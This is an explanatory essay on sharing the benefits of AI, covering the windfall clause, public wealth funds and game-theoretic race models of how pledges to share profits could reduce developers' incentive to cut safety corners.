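# Sharing the benefits of AI: can a fairer division also make the transition safer?

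## What benefit sharing is and why it is linked to safety

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to give others part of the gains from AI, whether money, access to AI systems, or the resources to build them. Groups that disagree about much else have called for it. The UN's AI Advisory Body warned in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that widening digital divides could leave the benefits with a few states, companies and individuals. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made "broadly distributed benefits" the first principle of its charter. China lists shared benefits among the three principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative, and officials in the Trump administration have pressed for wider access to American AI abroad to counter rivals in emerging markets. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) collected these calls in *Options and Motivations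 for International AI Benefit Sharing* and found that their motives and plans varied widely.

Most calls for benefit sharing appeal to fairness or national advantage. A smaller group of writers also argues that companies and governments have less reason to rush, and more reason to accept limits on dangerous work, if they expect a share of the gains even when a rival builds advanced AI first. Understanding that argument requires knowing who builds advanced AI and why they are in a hurry.

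### Who builds advanced AI, and why they hurry

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, which are single AI systems that can write, program, translate and answer questions across many fields. Dennis and colleagues use "frontier AI states" for the countries that host such companies. In January 2025 these were chiefly the United States and China, with firms in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) trying to join them. The group is small because training a frontier model is expensive. Training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data, takes enormous computing power ("compute"). The compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million and that for Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million. A 2024 forecast put the cost of a single training run at up to $1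 billion by 2027. The UN's AI Advisory Body found that none of the top hundred computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country.

Being first brings a company customers and gives its home country leverage over others. An early lead may also grow, because developers increasingly train models on synthetic data generated by other AI systems, and whoever has the best system can produce the best synthetic data. If AI came to do most paid work, income would shift from workers to the owners of the AI. Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) gives more extreme, speculative examples, in which a leading state has new weapons of mass destruction, enormous wealth and technology that makes it immune to nuclear attack.

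The prize could turn out smaller than that. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly published models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models has fallen fast. Analysts at ORF Middle East, a think tank, judged in 2026 that openly published Chinese models were good enough for most business uses at a fraction of the price of American ones. But contestants race for the prize they expect, and several governments and companies expect a large one.

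Haste raises the risk of disaster because safety work takes time. A developer that holds a model back for months of testing loses customers to a rival willing to take more risk. If the testing averts a catastrophe, everyone gains, including the rival. Each developer therefore has reason to take more risk than would be best for all of them together. A race here means a competition in which developers gain by being first and so are tempted to spend less on safety. The main fear is about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of an AI system that could cause mass harm through misuse or loss of control, for example in cyberattacks or weapons design. Dennis and colleagues base this reasoning on formal models of competition and on researchers' worries, and they cite no accident that a race has caused.

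### What there is to share

Dennis and colleagues define international benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They group the options by what is shared: development resources, access to finished systems, or financial proceeds.

Development resources are the compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods needed to build AI. In October 2026 the World Bank announced a plan to share compute through pay-as-you-go use of graphics processing units, the specialised chips on which AI runs, according to Down To Earth's *World Bank launches first digital strategy* (2026). The scheme would start in Africa and Latin America and spare each government the expense of building its own data centre. To make use of the chips, a country also needs engineers, data, electricity and an internet connection. In 2025 only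 23% of people in low-income countries were online, compared with 94% in high-income ones.

Sharing access means letting people use AI systems that already exist. Price is one obstacle. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide, and a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average income in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income. A developer could charge less in poorer places, as Netflix and Microsoft already do, but Dennis and colleagues knew of no leading AI developer that set its prices on such a sliding scale. Public bodies can also pay for tools that the market neglects. In NDTV Profit's *The Emerging-Market AI Divide* (2026), the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, promoted "small AI", meaning modest applications that help farmers raise yields or teachers adapt their lessons. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a more ambitious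 design, an international "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or build advanced systems and distribute them to people whom private firms serve badly.

How people get access to AI matters as much as the price. Under controlled access, people use a system through a service that its owner can monitor, restrict and withdraw. A developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run or alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

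Financial proceeds are the profits and tax revenue that AI generates. OpenAI originally had a rule that investors' returns above a certain level would go to a non-profit organisation, which could distribute them as it saw fit. By January 2025, press reports described a plan to abandon the rule. Under a similar arrangement, the windfall clause, a firm makes a binding promise, before it is rich, to give away a set share of any profits large enough to be a noticeable fraction of world economic output. Governments could tax AI profits and spend the money on foreign aid, though in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. They could also buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses the public investment funds of Singapore and Abu Dhabi as models for this approach. One advantage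 of sharing money is that recipients can spend it on clinics or roads if they need those more than AI. Another is that a cash transfer doesn't give anyone a dangerous AI system.

### The borders with trade and with power

Ordinary trade also spreads AI. By early 2025, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because the makers wanted customers. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this passive spread through markets from deliberate mechanisms for distributing the gains, and only the deliberate kind counts as benefit sharing. A fair test is whether recipients get something the market would not have given them, or would have given them later or at a higher price.

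It is hard to say whether some programmes count as benefit sharing. The UAE launched a $1 billion initiative in November 2025 to help African countries adopt AI in fields such as health care and farming. The initiative also aims to open markets for Emirati technology firms, and an arm of the state finances those firms' exports, in some cases by lending to the governments that buy from them. By November 2026, according to an official in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026), inquiries for the money exceeded the whole allocation, and much of that interest came from UAE exporters. An African ministry may well get a data centre it could not otherwise have financed, but it may also get a loan to buy something a firm was already trying to sell it. The $20 million fund that South Korea and the Asian Development Bank set up the same month,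 described in WAM's *ADB, Republic of Korea establish $20 million fund to expand AI* (2026), is a fiftieth of the size but more clearly a form of sharing, since it pays for technical assistance, research and project preparation.

Benefit sharing also differs from power sharing, a term Justen uses for sharing that changes the balance of power between giver and receiver. Justen considers what the United States might offer other states. Money, energy, medical technology or monitored use of an American model would normally leave the balance unchanged. The weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology, or a veto over how the most advanced systems are developed and used would shift it. A giver who wants to avoid such a shift can offer narrow tools instead of general ones, or models one to three generations behind the best. It can also filter the models' answers, limit their speed and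 keep the right to cut off access.

Justen admits that the line between sharing benefits and sharing power is fuzzy, since a very large payment that nobody can revoke also makes the recipient stronger. The distinction still matters because the two can secure different agreements. If the United States wanted China to stop its most advanced AI work, China would have to consider that the United States might later break its word, keep sole control of a powerful technology and leave China with little in return. Money might not be enough to settle that fear, so Justen thinks power sharing should remain an option for the largest bargains.

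### Three motives that can collide

Dennis and colleagues name three motives for sharing the benefits of AI. Some supporters want economic growth and development in low- and middle-income countries, along with help for workers whose jobs AI takes over. Others want technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and without undue outside control. The third motive is geopolitical, and includes both the wish of leading states to win allies and markets and the safety goals of drawing countries into common standards, easing the race, and spreading defensive tools such as those that detect cyberattacks or new epidemics.

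The same programme can serve one of these motives and undermine another. A health ministry in a poor country might receive cheap access to an American model over the internet. Its clinics may improve within months, as supporters of growth hoped. Over the years, however, the clinics would come to depend on a service that a foreign company, or the government behind it, can switch off. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), written for the G7 group of rich democracies, warns that a small number of providers can restrict or withdraw access. Contracts can increase this dependence, for instance by forbidding the recipient to build competing models. Dennis and colleagues point out that anyone who cares about self-determination will see the dependence as a harm, while a government seeking influence may see it as a success.

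If the ministry gets chips and training for local engineers instead, the country gains independence, but the other aims may suffer. According to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026), many developing countries carry heavy public debt and have little room for costly AI industrial policy, so the opportunity within reach is to adopt existing tools. On safety, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the concern that international coordination on the responsible use of compute becomes harder once many states have a substantial amount of it. Cash avoids both problems but does little to give the recipient a say in how AI develops.

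Some writers try to remove the conflict between sharing and safety by including safety in the definition of benefit sharing. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety", and makes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars. This is a sensible policy goal, but the definition is less useful than the broader one for finding out whether sharing makes the world safer, because it already includes part of the answer.

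### The claims for and against

There are two safety arguments for sharing. The first is that it weakens the motive to race. If the loser still receives a good part of the prize, there is less to gain from cutting corners to win. Dennis and colleagues argue that a state that trusts the promise of a share may do better by investing less in its own AI than by entering a risky winner-take-all race.

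The other claim is that sharing benefits persuades states to join agreements. Every state gains if all of them follow common safety rules, but each may prefer to leave the burden to others, and states with young AI industries may fear that the rules will hold them back. A benefit offered in return for joining, called a side payment, could persuade states that would otherwise refuse. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Justen takes up, a coalition of states would regulate AI at home, keep high-risk systems from spreading, and share benefits with its members to make up for the burden. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes a draft treaty that pairs a limit on computing power with a promise to distribute AI's benefits, though the promise is one sentence long and mentions no amounts.

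The racing claim concerns the few companies and states that could plausibly win the race. The participation claim covers many more countries, including suppliers of chips and machinery, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, and countries that will never train a frontier model but could host people who misuse one. It also covers the middle powers. Chatham House, a British think tank, judges that their anxiety about access to frontier technology has made them less inclined to support strict governance. Neither claim settles whether recipients should have to accept conditions to get their share or are owed it regardless.

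Critics respond with three claims, the first of which is that disputes over shares delay agreements. Benefit sharing invites many distributive disputes, which are disagreements over who pays and who gains rather than whether to cooperate at all. Negotiators would have to settle whether every state receives the same amount or population decides, whether the poorest countries come first, and whether the money goes to governments or straight to citizens. They could spend years on such questions while the AI systems they meant to regulate grow more powerful.

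Critics also argue that sharing spreads dangerous capabilities. Wider access to models and chips gives more people the chance to misuse them. It can also bring countries that had no hope of leading into the AI race, and more competitors could make the race more reckless.

Finally, they claim that the promises would not be kept. No world court can force a rich state to pay what it has pledged, and a state or company that pulled far enough ahead through AI might be able to break its word with almost no consequences. A country that had wound down its own AI programme in return for a share would then have neither.

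## The windfall clause: a firm's promise to give away very large profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the clause in detail as a contract, with a schedule of payments and several possible recipients. O'Keefe and colleagues feared that AI could put many people out of work, through no fault of their own, while the shareholders of a few firms collected most of the gains. The clause might also ease the race to develop AI, but they argued for it mainly because of how it would distribute the wealth.

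### What a signatory would owe

Any organisation that builds or uses AI capable of earning a windfall could sign a windfall clause, though O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on private companies because they lead the field. The other party to the contract is a distributor, which receives the money and spends it or passes it on. Profit means a year's income before income tax. The firm must count its subsidiaries' profits with its own, so that it can't avoid its obligation by booking earnings elsewhere.

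The amount the firm owes depends on its profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. This measure adjusts for economic growth, since a profit that looks enormous today might look ordinary in a much larger economy. The illustrative schedule works like income tax bands, with each higher rate applying only to the profit inside its own band. The firm always keeps at least half of each additional dollar before tax, so it never gains by holding its profits down.

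Suppose a firm earned $2 trillion in a year. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world output for 2025 at $118.2 trillion, at market exchange rates, in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The schedule then gives these amounts:

| Profit as a share of world output | The same band in dollars | Rate | Owed on a $2 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | up to $118 billion | 0% | nothing |
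| 0.1% to 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion | 1% | $10.6 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 20% | $163.6 billion |
| 10% to 100% | above $11.8 trillion | 50% | nothing |

The firm would owe about $174 billion, or 8.7% of its profit. Using the IMF's forecast of $126.3 trillion for world output in 2026, the thresholds rise and the firm would owe about $159 billion.

The choice of how to measure world output is less obvious but matters more. Economists also measure it at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries. The IMF's 2025 figure on that measure is $210.3 trillion, so the same firm would stay below the 1% line and owe only about $18 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a body such as the World Bank supply the figure, and they expect few costly disputes over it, but the contract would have to specify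 which measure to use.

They offer the rates as a starting point for discussion. The 1% rate is close to the share of profit a typical large American company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate. Payments start well before profits reach 1% of world output, the level they count as a true windfall, so that the firm and the distributor can practise while little money is at stake.

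### Nvidia has crossed the lowest threshold

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough at the time to leave the 0% band. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world output. AI has since raised the profits of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, above the threshold. Nvidia (2026) reported $141.5 billion of income before tax for the year to 25 January 2026, or 0.12% of 2025 world output. Had Nvidia signed the clause, it would have owed 1% of the $23.3 billion above the threshold, or about $233 million.

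Nvidia's profits have grown quickly since. For the six months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported another $141.4 billion before tax, including $23.7 billion from gains on shares it held in other companies. In the next quarter it made $65.3 billion after tax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). With one quarter still to come, it would already owe at least $800 million under the schedule.

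With world output measured at purchasing power parity, Nvidia's profit for the year to January would have fallen short of the lowest threshold. Even at market rates, the profit would have had to grow more than eightfold to reach 1% of world output, so it was far from a windfall on either measure.

### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how to divide the money among countries, but they sketch three possible distributors.

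A "Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund" would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would make grants to the projects that improve the most lives per dollar. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve one that mainly benefited their own country. A "Windfall Trust" would make every living person, or every adult, an equal beneficiary. The $174 billion in the example comes to about $21 each for some 8.2 billion people. The third sketch, an "AI for Good Fund", would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the UN's development goals in areas such as health and infrastructure.

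Grants and cash payments each have advantages. O'Keefe and colleagues cite GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which found that malaria prevention and some other health programmes did more good per dollar than handing out cash. But equal payments leave officials less money to steer towards their favourites and give everyone a reason to want the contract honoured.

### Why signing early is cheap

O'Keefe and colleagues use a calculation to address the doubt that any company would promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. They imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year in 2010 dollars, based on a forecast of world output for 2060. They assume the payments would continue forever.

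Investors value money due in forty years far below money due today. O'Keefe and colleagues cut the value of each payment by 10% for each year of delay, roughly what it costs internet software firms to raise capital. The endless series of payments then has a present cost of $64.9 billion. Since there is only a 1% chance of having to pay, the expected cost of signing is $649 million. The more usual formula, which divides by 1.1 for each year instead of multiplying by 0.9, gives about $1.1 billion. Either way, the promise costs a large company little. Gilead Sciences, the biggest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million in that year alone.

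The low expected cost also matters in law, because directors must act in their company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would judge the decision to sign by its expected cost on that day. They compare signing to Facebook's grant of share options to Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. By 2013 he had made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. In hindsight that is an absurd salary for a small company, but the grant was a reasonable bet when Facebook made it.

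A promise to share could also benefit the firm by winning over customers, helping it recruit AI researchers, many of whom prefer employers they consider responsible, and making governments less eager to tax or seize it. The last motive has a precedent. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and worried about criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

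These benefits would begin at signing, and the costs would come later, if ever. But signing stops being cheap once success looks likely. If the same firm had a 10% chance of owing the same sum within ten years, the same method would put the cost of signing at about $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore called the project time-sensitive. In the October 2026 blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) described multi-trillion-dollar share offerings by OpenAI and Anthropic as drawing closer. Investors who pay such prices expect very large profits, so the promise would cost those two companies far more today than in 2020. The firms most likely to earn a windfall thus have the strongest reason not to sign.

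### Limits, and the comparison with tax

O'Keefe and colleagues write that they are "not very confident" that the clause should be adopted, all things considered. They note that a firm could not lawfully evade it by paying its shareholders first and leaving a binding debt unpaid. Selling the profitable AI system to a company that has not signed wouldn't help either, because the sale price would count as profit. They concede that other loopholes probably remain, and that a firm rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to resist paying it.

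Investors pose a harder problem because they may prefer companies that have not signed, which would put firms that have at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest issuing new shares whose owners have a claim on the windfall ahead of the donation. This would protect new investors but weaken the promise. If a firm signed when it had 100 shares and later issued 900 exempt ones, the clause would cover only a tenth of its profits.

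The clause also applies to each firm's profits rather than to total profits, so it raises much less when profits are spread across several firms. On 2025 figures, a single firm that earned $10 trillion would owe about $1.8 trillion. Ten firms that earned $1 trillion each would together owe $88 billion, about a twentieth as much, even if AI had put just as many people out of work. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that other policies would have to cover such cases. The clause does not give the public any say over the technology either.

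A tax would avoid some of these weaknesses. Governments can compel payment from firms that would never volunteer, and elected legislatures have a better claim to decide who gets the money than the parties to a private contract. Tax also applies to ordinary profits. Nvidia's income tax expense for the year to January 2026 was $21.4 billion, about ninety times what it would have owed under the clause.

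O'Keefe and colleagues still see two advantages in the clause over a tax. A company can sign without waiting for a legislature, and before it has the money to lobby against a tax. A tax also mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it, probably a rich one in the case of AI, whereas the distributor could spend money anywhere. They do not want the clause to block taxation, and tentatively suggest that a well-designed and widely accepted global tax should replace it, with an independent body deciding whether a given tax qualifies.

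### Public funds and early ownership

A public wealth fund would hold shares in AI companies and use the returns for the public. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss an international version that would give everyone in the world dividends and a vote. It would start working without waiting for a windfall, and it would spread some control as well as money. But buying large stakes is expensive, and company boards have ways to stop a buyer whose stake passes 10% or 15%. The share structure of Alphabet, Google's parent company, makes a meaningful purchase impossible.

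Bernie Sanders, an American senator, proposed in June 2026 that the government take the shares as a tax. His bill, which The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* describes, would make leading AI firms with at least $200 million in yearly revenue hand over half their stock, once. The resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, which Sanders estimates at more than $1,000 for each American. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use the fund's votes to block company decisions it judged harmful to the country.

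Under the windfall clause, a firm pays nothing until its profits pass $118 billion. The Sanders fund would collect far sooner and, unlike the clause, would include voting rights. But it would leave out everyone outside the United States and tie American voters' incomes to the success of the companies their government is supposed to regulate.

The idea has support from several directions. *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reported that most Americans favoured making AI firms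 hand over half their stock.

Supporters point to Norway and Alaska, whose funds grew out of oil wealth. Norway's is now worth $2.3 trillion, and Alaska's pays residents every year. Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually finance such funds. Sanders argues that AI is also a public resource, because developers trained it on the writing, art and code of millions of people. Much of the dispute is about whether this training gives the public a claim to AI like a state's claim to its oil.

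None of these AI funds exists yet. In October 2026 Cameron still described the wealth fund as an idea in circulation, and the windfall clause also remains a proposal. The United States has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, but a stake in one company is not a fund that pays the public a share of AI's gains. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends government stakes like this one for their civic benefits.

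A company can also spread ownership early, without a state fund, by giving away shares while they are still cheap. When Google prepared to sell shares to the public in 2004, it promised its charitable foundation about 1% of its equity and profits, and it followed through the next year. A foundation that already holds shares gains from any rise in their value, whether or not the company ever comes near 1% of world output. It also doesn't have to collect a debt from a company that has since become very powerful. The drawback is that founders and investors give up something valuable immediately, whereas under the windfall clause they promise only money they will probably never earn.

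## How sharing the prize can make a race safer

Whether a windfall clause would make a race safer, as well as spread wealth, depends on why firms cut corners and how much they would change their behaviour if losing were less bad for them. Researchers usually study these questions with small mathematical models. Many build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams competing to create the first very powerful AI.

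### Why firms in a race cut corners

Each team in the model has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It also chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. No other team finishes, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

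A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad a team thinks a rival's victory is. At an enmity of 0, the team is equally happy for anyone to win, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two firms have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5, and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be careful and sets its safety at 0.8, for a score of 0.4. The follower can beat that score by dropping its safety just below 0.5. It would then win with about a 50% chance of a safe AI, which is worth about 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.4 to it, half of the leader's 80% chance of a safe AI. So the follower cuts its safety, and the leader has to cut its own in response.

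The cuts to safety stop when the leader's level reaches 0.6. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, and a 30% chance of a safe victory is worth no more to it than losing. The leader wins, with a 40% risk of disaster. In general, the winner's safety equals its capability lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here, 0.3 divided by 0.5 gives 0.6. A lead of 0.5 or more would have let the leader take every precaution and still win.

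To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than recklessness, because leads tend to be large compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use a base case of two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, which they consider neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. The average risk of disaster is then 22.9% (calculated here from the published formulas, like the other figures for this model below). For two firms and a maximum of 2, the formula simplifies to e/2 − e²/12, where e is enmity.

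More teams make the race more dangerous when everyone knows everyone's capability, because the runner-up is then more likely to be close behind. The race also becomes more dangerous as firms learn more about capabilities. In the base case, firms that knew nobody's capability, not even their own, would choose complete safety, since a small cut in precautions would rarely decide the race. The risk would be 18.8% if each firm knew only its own capability, and 22.9% if all capabilities were public. Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to total ignorance in 2013, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

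### What a pledge to share changes

Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to this model, under which the winner gives away a share t of the prize. Firms may value the causes that receive the money less than the money itself, so a parameter w measures how much they dislike donating. It runs from 0, where a donated dollar is as good as a dollar kept, to 1, where giving the money away is as bad as a disaster.

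With a pledge of half the prize (t = 0.5) and a mild dislike (w = 0.2), winning safely is worth 0.9 instead of 1, because the firm keeps half and values the donated half at 0.8 of its worth. Losing to a safe rival is worth 0.65 instead of 0.5, because the loser resents the half that the rival keeps but gets most of the satisfaction from the half that goes to good causes. Losing is now nearly three-quarters as good as winning, up from half as good.

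Bova and colleagues show that the clause makes the firms behave as though their enmity had been multiplied by (1 − t)/(1 − tw). Here the multiplier is 0.5/0.9, which lowers their effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.28. Average disaster risk falls from 22.9% to 13.2%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.67, even though each has promised to give away half of its possible winnings, because a safe win by one of them is now more likely.

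In the example with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, the leader's safety would rise from 0.6 to 1. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.65. A careful leader would have lost without the clause, but with it the follower no longer finds it worthwhile to gamble on overtaking.

The clause makes the race safer because the loser values the donated money. If both firms thought the donation worthless (w = 1), the multiplier would be 1 and the clause would have no effect on safety. For the firms, donating half the prize would then be the same as destroying that half, which lowers the value of victory and of a safe defeat in the same proportion and so leaves the temptation to gamble unchanged.

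The size of the pledge matters too. The schedule of O'Keefe and colleagues takes 8.7% of a $2 trillion profit. With the same mild dislike, a pledge of that size lowers the risk in the base case only from 22.9% to 21.4%. A clause can therefore share a great deal of money without noticeably slowing a race, so the safety case needs a stricter one.

### Why every competitor must sign

A firm can benefit from a windfall clause without signing it, so each firm would prefer the other to sign first. If a rival that has signed wins, it donates to the same causes whether or not the other firm signed. If only one of the two firms in the base case signed the half-prize clause, its expected payoff would fall from 0.578 to 0.574, while the other firm's would rise to 0.669, almost as much as if both had signed.

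Bova and colleagues address this with a rule based on assurance contracts, in which a pledge takes effect only once enough other people have made it. The winner has to pay only if every competitor has signed. No firm then risks being the only one to give its winnings away, and none can benefit from the others' pledges without signing. Each firm chooses between everyone being bound and nobody being bound.

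The rule also gives every competitor a veto. A single laboratory that cares more about national prestige than profit could keep the clause from taking effect, and Bova and colleagues leave for future work how to include competitors abroad that are not firms. Dropping the rule might not help much, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. With all three racing, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one laboratory slowed to the pace best for all three together, the other two would slow only part of the way, and the probability would fall to 57%. If all three slowed to that pace, it would fall to 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, and the laboratories in the model hold back research instead of giving away money, but partial participation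 is likely to disappoint in both cases.

### When firms would want to join

If the firms pledged the entire prize, they would have nothing left to race for, so they would all choose complete safety and each would receive 1 − w whoever won. A firm should therefore accept even this extreme clause if 1 − w is more than it expects without one. In the base case it expects 0.58, so it would sign as long as w, its dislike of the donation, was below 0.42. Bova and colleagues are particularly encouraged by how this limit changes as the race gets worse.

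| Race | Disaster risk without a clause | Each firm's expected payoff without a clause | Highest dislike at which firms would pledge everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 22.9% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Five firms instead of two | 45.2% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Enmity of 1 instead of 0.5 | 41.7% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Maximum capability of 0.5 instead of 2 | 66.7% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A firm expects less from a more dangerous race, so it should be more willing to trade its chance of a huge prize for safety. With five firms, the limit of 0.67 is higher than the enmity of 0.5, so the firms would sign even if they would rather a competitor kept the money than have it go to the clause's chosen causes. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against deliberately making a race more dangerous to get firms to negotiate, since the negotiations might fail and leave everyone worse off.

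These firms sign before they know who is ahead, and whichever firm turns out to lead may regret the promise. Bova and colleagues nevertheless conclude that firms would rarely want to leave. They reason that a clause that suits the leader is often easier to find once capabilities are public, because a leader with a rival close behind benefits greatly from making that rival less eager to race.

This reasoning works for close races. But a leader that is already far enough ahead to take every precaution gets no extra safety from the clause and still has to give money away. In the base case, the lead is that large in about 56% of races. With a half-prize clause and a dislike of 0.2, the leader would prefer no clause in about 60% of all races. Bova and colleagues show that a leader will often accept some clause, but it may be much weaker than the one the leader signed. The best pledge is about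 45% of the prize for a leader with a safety of 0.6, and zero for a leader that is already safe.

This endangers safety less than one might think from the percentages. In the races where the leader would want to leave the clause, its lead already lets it choose a safety of at least 0.9. If the clause collapsed, that would mainly hurt the trailing firm, which does better under the clause in every race, and the people who were to receive the money. But a follower that foresees the collapse has less reason to rely on the clause, and any firm that wins safely would be richer if it didn't pay.

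### A chief executive who steers the donations

All of these results assume that the winner and loser value the donated money equally. A writer using the name Larks argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that they probably won't. Normally, a chief executive personally controls a small part of a company's profits, and most of the rest belongs to shareholders. Under the clause, a large part of the profits goes to good causes, and Larks expects management to have most of the say over which ones.

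One reader illustrated the change with numbers, in a summary that Larks endorsed. A founder who owns 10% of a company can spend 10% of its profits on anything. If the company must donate half its profits, the founder can spend only 5% freely but may also direct the 50% that goes to charity. Many executives would prefer the second arrangement. They couldn't buy yachts with the charitable money, but very rich people often care more about political and social causes than about yachts, and "the benefit of humanity" is vague enough to include almost any cause.

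Rivals would find the same arrangement alarming. An executive who loses the race today can still own shares in the winner, perhaps through an index fund. The clause would take money from those shareholders and let a competitor spend it on causes the loser may detest. Technology executives are politically active and often disagree with one another, so the clause could make winning matter more to them.

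The race model can include this objection if the winner and loser can dislike the same donation to different degrees. Suppose the pledge is half the prize, the winner is as happy to direct the money as to keep it (a dislike of 0), and the loser finds the donations nearly as bad as a disaster (0.8). Winning safely is still worth 1. Losing is worth 0.25 for the half the winner keeps and 0.10 for the donated half, or 0.35 in total. The effective enmity is therefore 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 without the clause, and average disaster risk rises from 22.9% to about 29%.

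The clause can backfire even when the loser is less hostile than this. If the winner doesn't dislike the donation, the clause makes the race more dangerous whenever the loser would rather see the winner keep the money, that is, whenever the loser's dislike of the donation exceeds the enmity. This holds for any pledged share, and a larger share makes the effect stronger. But firms that understood the arrangement in advance and had an equal chance of winning would refuse it, because it would lower their expected payoff from 0.58 to 0.48, so the danger comes from executives who are confident that they will choose the charities.

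One commenter replied to Larks that the original proposal puts the money in a trust outside the developer's control. If the trust were really independent, it would remove the chief executive's larger prize. Larks answered that he knew of no firm that had signed such a clause and set up a legally binding trust, and that management would have great discretion over how to set one up. Another suggestion was board oversight. Larks thought this would stop the worst abuses but leave executives free to choose among respectable causes, particularly in technology companies whose founders control the votes or fill the boards with friends.

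Larks's own remedy is to fix the beneficiaries in advance. If every firm named the same recipients, firms would care much less about which of them distributed the money. He lists several candidates, including an equal cash payment to every person and a payment to the United States government, and finds drawbacks in each. Paying shareholders in proportion to their holdings would also take the choice away from executives, but he points out that this is close to having no clause. In the model, a list of recipients that winner and loser value equally never raises the effective enmity. Equal cash payments to everyone look promising for this reason, because even though most executives would not be excited by them, few would race to stop a rival from making them.

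### A race with more than one round

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and the race ends when one team wins. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, doubt that AI development has such a definite end. It may be a perpetual race to stay ahead of competitors. Being first may not even be an advantage, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

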